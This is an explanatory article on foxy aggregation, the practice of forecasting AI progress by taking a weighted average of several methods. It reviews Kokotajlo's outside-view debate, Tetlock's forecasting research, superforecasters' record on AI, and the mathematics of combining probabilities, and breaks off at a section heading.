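# Foxy aggregation: averaging several forecasting methods to predict AI progress

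## What is foxy aggregation, and where does the name come from?

In foxy aggregation, a forecaster answers one question by several methods, such as a trend line, a count of similar past cases and a survey of experts, and then averages the answers. The forecaster gives more weight to the methods that seem more trustworthy, choosing the weights by judgment rather than by formula. Some people who try to predict when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability use this approach.

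The name comes from *Taboo "Outside View"*, which the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo posted in June 2021 on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. He defines the practice as using multiple methods to compute an answer and then making the final forecast "some intuition-weighted average of those methods". In his example, a speaker finds a model compelling but says "to stay foxy I'm only assigning it 50% weight". Suppose the model gives an 80% chance that human-level AI arrives by a certain date, and everything else the speaker considers gives 20%. With half the weight on each, the forecast is 50%.

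The name "foxy" comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who sorted political forecasters into foxes, who combine many small ideas, and hedgehogs, who apply one big idea everywhere. In his data, the foxes forecast better.

### The inside view and the outside view

Kokotajlo coined the phrase while arguing about two other terms, the "outside view" and the "inside view". The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in *Beware the 'inside view'*, traces that distinction to the 1970s, when he was part of a team in Israel writing a high-school textbook on decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take, and the guesses clustered around two years. Then he asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Despite knowing this, the expert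 had also guessed about two years.

The book took eight more years. Kahneman calls the close match a fluke and argues on more general grounds that a well-chosen class of similar cases gives a baseline, which the forecaster then adjusts for how the current case differs.

Kahneman and Dan Lovallo set out the distinction formally in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). A forecaster taking the inside view studies the plan and its obstacles, imagines scenarios and extrapolates current trends, while one taking the outside view ignores those details and looks at the statistics of a class of similar cases. This second method is now usually called reference class forecasting. Kahneman and Lovallo thought the outside view was much more likely to give a realistic estimate when people apply both approaches with equal skill, though they conceded that it would miss extreme and exceptional events.

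The economist Robin Hanson brought the idea to the online circles where Kokotajlo later encountered it. In a mailing-list message titled *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) asked whether people overestimate technical change because they picture the process that will produce an innovation instead of checking how long similar innovations took. His later blog post *Beware the Inside View* quotes the 1993 paper at length, including the lines that Kokotajlo uses to show what "outside view" originally meant.

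### Many outside views

Anyone who takes the outside view has to choose a reference class, and different classes give different answers. *Multitudinous outside views* (2020), written by a superforecaster (one of the top performers in Tetlock's forecasting tournaments), gives the example of predicting how long Kim Jong-Un will live. Male life expectancy in North Korea is 68. His brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. The most apt class may be dictators of small nuclear powers who know what happened to Gaddafi after he gave up his weapons program, but Kim is its only member. The superforecaster's solution is to consult several models, because "foxes consult many hedgehogs".

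Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, had already proposed this remedy in *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013). To avoid "reference class tennis", in which each side of a debate insists on its own reference class, he suggested using many classes and weighting each by how relevant it seems. In his example, a diner choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city combines predictions based on online reviews, a friend's opinion and the diner's usual liking for Asian food.

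Muehlhauser first combines outside views, then uses the inside view to correct the result. For example, if the diner has just eaten a fruit containing miraculin, a molecule that makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour, knowing this is a good reason to override the combined estimate. He deliberately writes "combination" rather than "averaging". Kokotajlo's definition does call for an average, but it can include any method, even a detailed causal model.

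Muehlhauser also wanted people to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". He argued that saying "the" makes a forecaster overconfident in one reference class and tends to end conversations that should move on to how much weight each class deserves.

A year later Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described a closely related practice in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, and acknowledged the overlap with Tetlock and Muehlhauser. In sequence thinking, a person combines their best guesses into a single model and accepts whatever follows. In cluster thinking, the person considers what several perspectives imply about a decision and weighs them against each other, limiting how much any uncertain perspective can contribute. A low-certainty argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty then gets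 no more weight than a low-certainty argument that it is ten times as promising.

Karnofsky worries that in sequence thinking, one bad step ruins the whole argument. He cites Hanson's case for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. The case rests on ten propositions, and Hanson gives each a probability between 50% and 80%. If just one of those probabilities should have been one in 100,000, the whole calculation would be far off. Karnofsky also quotes Tetlock's remark to the election forecaster Nate Silver that foxes often do inside their own heads what would otherwise take a whole group of hedgehogs.

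Unlike cluster thinking, though, foxy aggregation has to produce a forecast. Karnofsky recommends cluster thinking for making better decisions, and he says explicitly that a person can use it to choose a charity without ever forming a view on, say, how likely space colonization is.

### Kokotajlo's two lists

By 2021 Kokotajlo had noticed people, himself included, doing all sorts of things in the name of the outside view. He wrote down what he could remember from hundreds of conversations with dozens of people. His list of things that people describe as the outside view runs as follows:

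- reference class forecasting
- trend extrapolation, for instance extending the growth of the world economy to guess when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can) will arrive
- foxy aggregation
- bias correction, such as pushing one's forecast later because one's friends are a self-selected group who think AI is a big deal
- deference to the wisdom of the many, meaning expert surveys, markets or conventional wisdom
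- the anti-weirdness heuristic, or distrust of a claim because it sounds like science fiction
- priors, a starting sense of how likely such an event is, which may come from data or from raw intuition
- a model of AI timelines by the researcher Ajeya Cotra

The list for the inside view is about as mixed:

- having a "gears-level" model, an account of how the parts of a thing produce the outcome
- having any model at all
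- deference to the wisdom of the few, usually the people one trusts most on the subject
- intuition from detailed imagining, for example picturing today's AI systems scaled up a trillionfold
- trend extrapolation together with an argument for why that trend is the right one
- subject-matter expertise
- Cotra's model, again

Cotra's model is on both lists because the labels depend on the comparison. It looks like an inside view compared with a bare extrapolation of economic growth, but like an outside view compared with taking the word of Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Kahneman and Lovallo classed trend extrapolation as an inside view, whereas in Kokotajlo's conversations it tends to be classed as an outside view. Kokotajlo grants that some pattern may connect the entries on each list, but he thinks he could shuffle them all and come up with several other divisions at least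 as principled.

His complaint is partly about clarity. When someone says that an event is unlikely "on the outside view", the listener cannot tell whether a dataset of past cases stands behind the claim or only a feeling that it sounds odd. The more serious part concerns borrowed credit. Reference class forecasting has earned a good name: in 2005, as *From Nobel Prize to project management* relates, the American Planning Association was encouraging planners to use it alongside their traditional methods. Kokotajlo thinks the shared label passes that good name on to practices with much weaker evidence behind them. Bias correction is his example. The original research showed that people could correct biases by consulting reference classes. Someone who decides by feel how far to push a forecast, and considers only the biases on one side, is doing something else. (He also objects to the habit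 of adding up weighted inside and outside views on Tetlock's authority, an objection that turns on what Tetlock found.)

Kokotajlo guessed, without a count, that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" still involved reference classes. There is some support for a broader change in meaning, though not for the 20% figure. The EA Forum's reference entry *Inside vs. outside view* lists further senses of "inside view" and "outside view", such as private reasoning versus reasoning that takes other people's views into account, and LessWrong's entry similarly notes that the meaning may have expanded.

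His remedy was to "taboo" both terms, that is, to stop using them and say something more specific. He supplies fourteen replacements, most of them from the lists above, including foxy aggregation. He uses "analogy" for comparisons too loose or too few to count as a reference class, and "independent impression" for what a person would believe without deferring to anyone. He also includes "wild guess". He still thinks every one of these practices has its place.

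### The dispute over the taboo

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, replied in the comments that he had seldom seen the problem. In his experience, people who mention an outside view also indicate which kind they mean, and when they don't, one can ask. He preferred the milder fix of dropping "the" from "the outside view", which another reader had suggested in response to his essay *Is democracy a fad?* (2021). Garfinkel admitted that he had used the phrase in that essay and had arguably relied too heavily on one way of defining the reference class. If people give outside views too much weight, he thought, critics should argue that directly rather than try to resolve a disagreement about method by banning a phrase.

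Garfinkel also found the old terms useful in one case. Some people had argued that AI reached insect-level intelligence at about the time computers reached insect-level power, so human-level AI should arrive with human-level computing power. Garfinkel pointed out that the roboticists Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks had made their own insect comparisons decades earlier. He thought people impressed by the new argument had given too little weight to that record.

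Kokotajlo accepted that experiences differ but said that unclear speech was the smaller part of his complaint. His main complaint was that studies had given the term "outside view" a good reputation, which people were using to justify sloppy reasoning. He also said he was not arguing that one list was overrated and the other underrated, and that he would have written a very different post if he were. By the end, the two agreed on a lot, including that anyone who examines a particular forecast closely should name the method behind it.

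A later review on LessWrong was more critical. The reviewer found the inside/outside distinction helpful in practice, thought many entries on the lists were valid uses, and noted that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy" without anyone proposing to retire those words. The reviewer's main objection was that Kokotajlo's advice was too absolute, because he recommended tabooing the term permanently, while the reviewer saw tabooing as an exercise for recovering what one meant by a word. The reviewer also remembered the slogan "taboo the outside view" as bad for conversations. Kokotajlo called the reviewer's moderate version (pause, consider a more specific phrase, ask others what they mean) very sensible but stood by his own. He said other people had told him the slogan helped, asked for examples of harm, and suggested that a poll would be the ideal way to find out.

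Both men were arguing from memory about how conversations tend to go, so their exchange doesn't settle how large the problem is. The case for naming methods doesn't depend on its size, and even the reviewer recommends naming them.

### Foxy aggregation among its neighbors

Foxy aggregation differs from the other methods on the list where Kokotajlo found it because it combines the results of several methods. Reference class forecasting estimates a probability from past cases, bias correction adjusts a number the forecaster already has, and deference means adopting other people's beliefs. Foxy aggregation can include any of these. For instance, a forecaster who gives an expert survey 30% of the weight defers to the experts to that extent. Even an average of five methods can be an independent impression if the forecaster leaves out every survey and borrowed opinion.

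Garfinkel would not call foxy aggregation an outside view at all. By an outside view he meant statistical reasoning or, defined negatively, reasoning that does not lean much on deduction or on causal models of the thing in question. He thought most of Kokotajlo's list fit this description. Deferring to experts relies on experts usually being right, and the anti-weirdness heuristic relies on weird claims usually being wrong. Foxy aggregation might meet the negative definition, depending on where the weights come from, but it seemed to him "more of a meta-level thing". He seems right, because an average can consist entirely of causal models, in which case it contains no outside view. A good record for reference classes is therefore no evidence for foxy aggregation, which needs its own record.

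One LessWrong commenter criticized the name and suggested "multiple models" instead, arguing that new terms should make sense to people who have never heard of Tetlock's foxes. Kokotajlo's post, *Taboo "Outside View"*, gives a plainer alias in brackets, but it differs between copies. The Effective Altruism Forum copy has "multiple models", while the copies on LessWrong and the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, have "multiple methods". "Methods" is closer to the definition, since an expert survey isn't really a model, but neither alias refers to the weights.

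## Does Tetlock's research support it?

Tetlock's research supports foxy aggregation only indirectly. In his first large study, foxes forecast better than hedgehogs. In his second, combining many people's forecasts worked very well. But neither study tested the practice itself by having some forecasters average several methods and others use only one.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

Tetlock reported the fox result in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a book about political forecasts from 1987 to 2003. As Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) recount in *Forecasting Tournaments*, 284 experts made about 29,000 predictions, on subjects from the stability of multi-ethnic states to the growth of emerging markets. (Some accounts, such as WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, count more than 82,000, perhaps because one question often had three possible answers, each with its own probability.)

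Tetlock used a questionnaire to separate experts into foxes and hedgehogs. *Quiz*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reprints its thirteen items and rescales their weights so that scores run from −54 for a pure hedgehog to 54 for a pure fox. In the heaviest item, worth 7 points, people place themselves on the fox-hedgehog scale. Disliking questions that have many possible answers counts 6 points toward hedgehog, and staying eager to hear other opinions after making up one's mind counts 5 toward fox. No item covers how many methods a person applies to a question or whether they average the answers, so someone could score as a fox and still forecast everything by gut feeling.

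A follow-up post, *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, gives the accuracy scores from the book, on a scale where higher is better and the average expert scores zero:

| Forecaster or method | Score |
|---|---|
| Formal statistical models | 0.07 |
| Cautious extrapolation of each case's own trend | 0.035 |
| Aggressive extrapolation of each case's own trend | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Base rates for the whole period, including the future | 0.00 |
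| Random guessing | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Base rates from the recent past, restrictive version | −0.025 |
| Base rates from the recent past, expansive version | −0.045 |

Foxes did better than random guessing and hedgehogs did worse. But the formal models beat the foxes by more than the foxes beat the hedgehogs, and even simple extrapolation beat the foxes on average. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner give a slightly more favorable account in the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), saying that foxes sometimes beat the extrapolations, though not by a wide margin.

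Kokotajlo (2019) reviewed this research in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, written for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, two years before his post on the outside view. He took the success of the models and extrapolations as strong evidence for the outside view. That inference holds only if "outside view" includes trend extrapolation. The closest thing in the table to reference class forecasting is using base rates from the recent past, which did worse than chance.

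It is also unclear why the foxes did better. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, gives one of Tetlock's explanations: after a surprise, foxes revised their beliefs by about 59% of the amount required by probability theory, and hedgehogs by 19%. Hedgehogs were also far more likely to call an outcome certain or impossible, which hurts their scores badly when they are wrong. Larger revisions and less extreme probabilities would both improve a forecaster's score without any averaging of methods.

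One of Tetlock's experiments suggests that considering more possibilities can make forecasts worse. He gave experts several alternative scenarios before they made their forecasts, hoping they would think of outcomes they might otherwise overlook. The foxes' scores got worse because they gave too much credence to unlikely possibilities, while the hedgehogs dismissed scenarios that didn't fit their theories and scored the same as before. The experiment didn't test foxy aggregation, since scenarios aren't forecasting methods, but a forecaster who gives some weight to every available model could make the same mistake.

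According to Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (2011), the economist John Cochrane defended the hedgehogs by arguing that they excel at conditional forecasts, such as how much GDP would change after a big stimulus, whereas Tetlock had studied unconditional ones. The objection is fair, but it matters less for AI timelines, which are usually unconditional forecasts of when something will happen.

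### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament between five research teams. The questions were mostly about geopolitical events between a month and a year away, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers online.

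IARPA scored the teams with the Brier score, which measures how far a forecast is from what happened. For a yes-or-no question, let *p* be the forecast probability, and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In the original version of the score, which Kokotajlo uses, the forecaster then gets

2(*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.08 if the event happens and 1.28 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 80%, and is right 80% of the time, averages 0.32, which is about a middling score in this tournament. Always saying 50% gives a score of 0.5. The best superforecaster of the second year, Doug Lorch, scored 0.14.

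Tetlock and colleagues report that the project's best combined forecast beat the control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%. Kokotajlo puts the margin over the control group at 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. He infers that "60% better" means a Brier score 60% lower. The control group's forecast was a simple average of forecasts from untrained people working alone, so these margins over the control group measure what the project added to plain averaging.

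Tetlock and colleagues attribute the advantage to four sources. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters accounted for roughly 10%, training for about 10%, and working in teams or prediction markets for about another 10%. Better statistical methods of combining the forecasts added 35% over unweighted averaging. The project's algorithm gave more weight to people with good track records who updated often, then pushed the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%. An expert Kokotajlo interviewed thought the success of that last step was a fluke.

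The project also randomly assigned some forecasters to read a training module, which took about an hour. The training improved their Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with untrained forecasters, and the benefit appeared in all four years. The first-year lessons in probabilistic reasoning covered comparison classes (another name for reference classes), base rates, averaging, statistical models, the cautious use of historical data and common biases. The trial is good evidence that the training as a whole works, but it can't separate the effect of the advice on averaging from that of the other lessons.

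To find out which principles mattered, the researchers asked trained forecasters to tag their explanations with the principles they had used, and the forecasters tagged 69% of them. Using comparison classes was the only principle with a significant positive correlation with accuracy. A shorter AI Impacts page with the same title as Kokotajlo's review gives an average Brier score of 0.17 for forecasts tagged with comparison classes, against 0.26 for the next-best tag. This is weaker evidence than the trial, because forecasters chose which principles to use and on which questions. As Kokotajlo points out, questions with a good comparison class may be easier.

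### Averaging people and averaging methods

People cite Tetlock's work for three claims: that foxlike people forecast better, that averaging many people's forecasts helps, and that one person does better by averaging several methods. Foxy aggregation depends on the third, which has the least evidence.

*Expert Political Judgment* found that foxlike people forecast better. But Tetlock compared people's forecasting scores with the thinking style they already had, so a hedgehog who starts averaging may not forecast as well as a fox.

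The tournament tested averaging different people's forecasts much more thoroughly than averaging one person's methods. In its second year, apparently only Lorch beat the combined forecast. But the forecasters had different information and made different mistakes, whereas one person's methods may share that person's blind spots. The project also used a formula to weight forecasters by their track records, while someone using foxy aggregation sets the weights by intuition and often has no track record for any of the methods.

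Tetlock's evidence for averaging methods is mostly descriptive. Kokotajlo notes that in examples from Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, superforecasters who use reference classes often aggregate several of them. The book also recommends a "dragonfly eye", which means building many causal models of a problem and combining their results. But superforecasters also do many other things, such as reading a lot of news and revising their forecasts often, and nobody randomly assigned them to use one method or several, so this evidence can't show how much averaging methods improves their accuracy.

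Psychologists have tested a simpler kind of averaging, in which one person guesses twice. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler, in *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), asked people factual questions and later asked them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be more accurate than either guess, especially when the guesses were three weeks apart. Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig, in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (2009), asked people to date historical events, then to suppose that their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and guess again. Averaging helped more with these instructions than when people simply guessed twice. In both experiments, though, averaging with another person's guess helped more than averaging with one's own second guess. These results make foxy aggregation more plausible, but they come from equally weighted averages of two guesses about known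 facts, whereas foxy aggregation involves choosing weights for rival models of an uncertain future.

### What Tetlock advises

Kokotajlo seems ambivalent about foxy aggregation in his 2021 post. He lists it among the useful tools, but he also criticizes people who use some outside-view methods, add inside-view methods if they feel expert enough, and then take an intuition-weighted sum. He writes that this "is not Tetlock's advice" or the lesson of the forecasting tournaments. He admits that until recently he had sometimes forecast this way himself.

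His 2019 review summarizes what he thinks Tetlock does advise:

1. Break the question into sub-questions if they allow more rigorous methods.
2. Take the outside view of the sub-questions, and of the main question if possible, then adjust cautiously with the inside view.
3. Seek out other perspectives on the sub-questions and on how to divide the main question, and generate some yourself.
4. Repeat until further work brings little improvement.
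5. Base the final forecast on an aggregation of models, reference classes, other experts and so on.

The last step is very close to foxy aggregation, so Kokotajlo must be objecting to a particular way of setting up aggregation rather than to aggregation itself. In the recipe, the outside view means reference classes, which give the forecaster a starting point to adjust. Kokotajlo criticizes forecasters who use "outside view" to mean anything on his long list, then combine it with the "inside view" as if Tetlock had shown that these were the right two categories.

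He clarified this in the comments by ranking four procedures. Tetlock's recipe came first because it had "some empirical evidence supporting it" as well as plausible arguments. A weighted sum of "inside" and "outside" methods came next, about equal with a weighted sum that divided the same methods in any other way. Bare intuition came last. He thought the weighted sums probably beat intuition because they force a forecaster to learn more about the case before making an intuitive judgment. He saw "basically zero evidence" that sorting methods into inside and outside worked better than sorting them at random.

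The commenter who had prompted the ranking was not persuaded, having used almost exactly the criticized procedure a few months earlier to form a view on AI timelines. The commenter thought it acceptable, especially for something quick, and argued that sorting methods into inside and outside views lets a forecaster choose how much weight to give each, and that non-experts should perhaps give most of the weight to the outside view. Kokotajlo answered that any way of sorting the methods allows this. He agreed that non-experts should forecast differently, but preferred to say specifically that they should defer more, rely more on reference classes if good ones exist, and trust their own models and intuitions less. He also conceded that he shouldn't have implied the method was "bogus", since he thought it overrated but not the worst available.

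Kokotajlo is right that Tetlock didn't test the inside/outside sum, but nobody in this exchange cites a trial of the five-step recipe either. The training experiment covered several parts of the recipe, which is some reason to rank it first, but it doesn't show how much better the recipe is than a weighted sum. Kokotajlo said he wasn't confident in the ranking.

### Does the evidence carry over to AI?

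The tournament questions had short horizons. In his earlier study, Tetlock found that expert accuracy fell toward chance about five years out. Kokotajlo acknowledged in 2019 that the research therefore provided no direct evidence about long-range AI forecasts. He still recommended imitating the tournament's best practices, because they seemed to be general truth-finding skills and because people who did well on one kind of geopolitical question tended to do well on others.

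Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more doubtful. Commenting on Kokotajlo's 2021 post, he argued that the experiments in which the outside view did well all involved drawing a new sample "from the same bag as previous samples". He considered picking five historical events and declaring AI to be the sixth much less reliable than predicting that you will buy Christmas presents late because you have done so every year. By his test, a forecaster is making an analogy if the new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from each other. Another commenter replied that the difference is one of degree, since deciding that this year belongs with the last ten also takes judgment.

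Yudkowsky had made the longer case in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He accepts the outside view for Christmas shopping. In a study he cites, people who described their shopping plans in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while the others expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. But when a new case has different causes from past cases, he thinks people often do better by building a causal model and testing it. He describes a startup founder who expected his company to grow no larger than the average firm in a related industry. Yudkowsky thought the founder should have asked who would use the product, because its main use was quite different from that of the related industry's products.

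He also worries that people have turned Tetlock's result into a rule that foxes are good, hedgehogs are bad and theories only cause trouble. He thinks accurate beliefs require both observation and theories that observation can test.

Kokotajlo cites this book against the inside/outside sum, which goes somewhat beyond what the book supports. Yudkowsky mainly objects to relying on loosely similar cases in place of causal models, and foxy aggregation can include any number of causal models. His argument does bear on the weights, because if AI has no close precedents, reference classes should get little weight, however well they did in the tournament.

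Garfinkel thought Tetlock's evidence still offered some support, though less as the questions and methods move further from those in the tournaments. He took Tetlock to have shown that people often forecast complex events very badly when they ignore outside views, so a rough outside view doesn't have to be very reliable to do better. He added that tournament forecasters also had many reference classes and no clear rule for choosing among them, but still managed. Kokotajlo agreed with this last point. It gives some reason to think that intuition can pick sensible inputs, at least for questions of the kind Tetlock asked.

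### How superforecasters have done on AI

Superforecasters have now made enough predictions about AI to test whether their skill at geopolitical forecasting carries over, and so far their record is poor. This is only indirect evidence about foxy aggregation, because the published results don't separate forecasters who averaged several methods from those who didn't.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Superforecasters had given probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the results that AI achieved on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension respectively. They had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International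 Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July 2025. On average, superforecasters gave these four outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, and both overestimated progress in some climate technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. But the median did not clearly beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, and experts in Tetlock's first study had also struggled to beat extrapolation. Participants' accuracy on the short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on risks by 2100, so it gave little guidance about whose long-term forecasts to trust.

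The pattern on AI continued. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. For instance, superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed that by July. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Those who had been too optimistic were mostly leaders of AI companies, and they were off by only a little. Experts also made some very large errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, but OpenAI announced in September 2026 that AI had solved one.

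Todd's account of his own errors is the closest of these results to foxy aggregation. In early 2025 he didn't know whether progress would continue at the faster pace seen since 2024 or return to the older trend, and his forecasts were often halfway between the two. Progress stayed on the faster trend, so his forecasts were too low. They were still better than most, because many other people had expected even less progress. Forecasting between the two trends made him less accurate than choosing the right one would have, but more accurate than choosing the wrong one.

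In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI compared a survey's median forecasts with the results on several benchmarks and found most of them fairly close. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best result was 40.7%. The exception was the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

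Superforecasters have also raised their estimates of AI's impact. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts from summer 2025 and spring 2026. Participants rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice the increase among experts, whose average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Even so, the superforecasters' near-term forecasts soon looked cautious. Their median forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.5 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

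## How are the answers combined, and when does averaging mislead?

Some strengths and weaknesses of foxy aggregation follow from arithmetic, as an invented example shows. A forecaster wants the probability that AI will reach some milestone by a set date. A trend line gives 70%, an expert survey gives 40%, and a count of similar past cases gives 10%. The forecaster trusts the trend line most, and so gives the three methods weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

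### Two kinds of average

The simplest way to combine the answers is the weighted mixture. The forecaster multiplies each probability by its weight and adds the results:

0.5 × 70% + 0.3 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 49%

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes this as the most frequently used rule in many fields, including meteorology and economics, and notes it often beats more sophisticated ones.

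The main alternative is the weighted geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 70% becomes 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. The forecaster takes the logarithm of each method's odds and averages the logarithms:

0.5 × 0.85 + 0.3 × (−0.41) + 0.2 × (−2.20) ≈ −0.14

Converting back gives odds of 0.87, or a probability of about 47%.

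The two rules nearly agree here, but they come apart when one method gives an extreme answer:

| Answer from past cases | Weighted mixture | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 47% | 25% |
| 0.0001% | 47% | 8% |

In the weighted mixture, a method with a weight of 0.2 can't move the forecast by more than 20 percentage points. The geometric mean of odds has no such limit, so one method that gives a probability very close to 0 or 1 can dominate the combined forecast.

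A LessWrong post, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, argues for averaging the methods' probabilities, which is exactly right if one method is roughly correct and the forecaster doesn't know which. Taking the geometric mean of odds instead can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose A, B and C are the only possible outcomes, and three experts each give 50% to a different one and 25% to the other two. Each outcome should get a third, but the geometric mean of odds gives each 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. Rescaling fixes the total, but then the forecast for A depends on whether anyone asked about B and C.

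One commenter on the post defended the geometric mean of odds with a simulation in which experts look at the same unfolding process at different times. Those who look later know more and tend to give more extreme probabilities, so it helps to give extreme forecasts more influence. The commenter added that averaging log odds has consistently beaten averaging probabilities on single yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. Random errors may also help explain this. According to *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, they push an average of probabilities toward 50%, because the scale stops at 0 and 1, while an average of log odds arguably avoids this problem.

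Karnofsky (2014), in *Worked example of the framework used in "Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty"*, gives another argument for a geometric mean, because it produces the same answer whether the forecaster updates each method on new information and then combines them, or combines them first and then updates the result. Suppose some news is twice as likely if AI will reach the milestone in time, which doubles every method's odds. The geometric mean of odds then gives 64% in either order, while the weighted mixture gives 62% if the forecaster updates first and 66% if the forecaster combines first.

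The gap appears only because the weights stayed fixed. The news was more likely under the trend line's forecast than under the past cases, so the trend line should gain weight. Once it does, both orders give 66%.

Karnofsky's example also shows that a geometric mean gives little weight to a very uncertain model. Alice is considering investing $1,000 in a friend's startup. Her own guess about its chances implies an expected value of $20,000, the returns of similar investors imply $1,454, and the opinions of two friends imply about $500. She represents her uncertainty about each figure as a probability distribution and takes the geometric mean of the three, which has a median of $960. If her own guess becomes far more optimistic (10⁵⁰ dollars) but also far more uncertain, the median falls to $896. If her guess instead becomes more robust, the median rises to $6,569. A plain average of the three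 dollar figures would be absurdly large in the 10⁵⁰ case. So the mixture limits how far one method can move a probability, but not an expected value.

For foxy aggregation, the mixture seems the better default, because the methods often rest on rival assumptions and a method may give a very low answer only because it leaves something out. Roussos (2020), in *Policymaking under scientific uncertainty*, also cautiously recommends it for policymakers whose experts disagree. He warns that any rule for combining answers depends on a value judgment hidden in the choice of scoring rule. For instance, if AI does reach the milestone, a forecast of 0.1% has a squared error of 0.998, compared with 0.81 for a forecast of 10%, but its logarithmic score is three times as bad.

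### Why averaging helps

The case for averaging rests on an identity. Let the squared error of a forecast be (*p* − *o*)², which is half the Brier score. Then, for the weighted mixture:

squared error of the average = weighted average of the squared errors − weighted spread of the answers

The spread is the weighted average of each answer's squared distance from the mixture, which here is 0.055. If AI reaches the milestone, the squared errors are 0.09 for the trend line, 0.36 for the survey and 0.81 for the past cases. Their weighted average is 0.315, so the 49% forecast has a squared error of 0.315 − 0.055 = 0.260. If AI misses the milestone, the forecast's squared error is 0.295 − 0.055 = 0.240.

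Because the spread can't be negative, the averaged forecast never does worse than its methods do on average, and its advantage grows as the methods differ more. This is true for any choice of weights, even when the methods are bad.

The average can still score worse than the best method. If AI reaches the milestone, the trend line alone would have scored 0.09, far better than 0.260. On a single yes-or-no question, the average can never beat the best method, because the method whose forecast was closest to the truth is always at least as close as the average. Over more than one question, though, the average can beat every method. For example, if two events both happen, and one method gave them 90% and 50% while another gave them 50% and 90%, each method has an average squared error of 0.13. Averaging the two methods gives 70% for both events and a score of 0.09.

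The identity also explains why it is useful to look for methods that differ. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves that if all the methods are equally accurate in expectation, the best fixed weights are those that maximize expected disagreement. The equal-accuracy condition matters because adding a wild guess also increases disagreement but usually adds more error than it removes.

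### Shared errors

Averaging removes only the errors that differ between methods. Suppose *n* methods are right on average, their errors have equal variance, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ. An equally weighted average then keeps this fraction of a single method's error variance:

ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*

If five methods have independent errors with equal variance, the error of their average has 20% of the variance of a single method's error. If each pair of errors instead has a correlation of 0.8, the figure is 84%, and adding more such methods can't bring it below 80%. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the methods share.

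In the invented example, the experts may have looked at the same trend line before they answered the survey, in which case the forecaster would be counting one piece of evidence twice. Agreement between methods is worth little until the forecaster has checked whether the methods share data or assumptions.

Sometimes, by contrast, an average is too cautious because the methods draw on separate evidence. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, two experts start at 50% on a claim, and each moves to 25% after seeing independent evidence. Each expert's evidence favors the claim being false by 3 to 1. Together, the evidence favors it being false by 9 to 1, so the right answer is 10%, but any average of the two forecasts is 25%.

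### Weights chosen by feel

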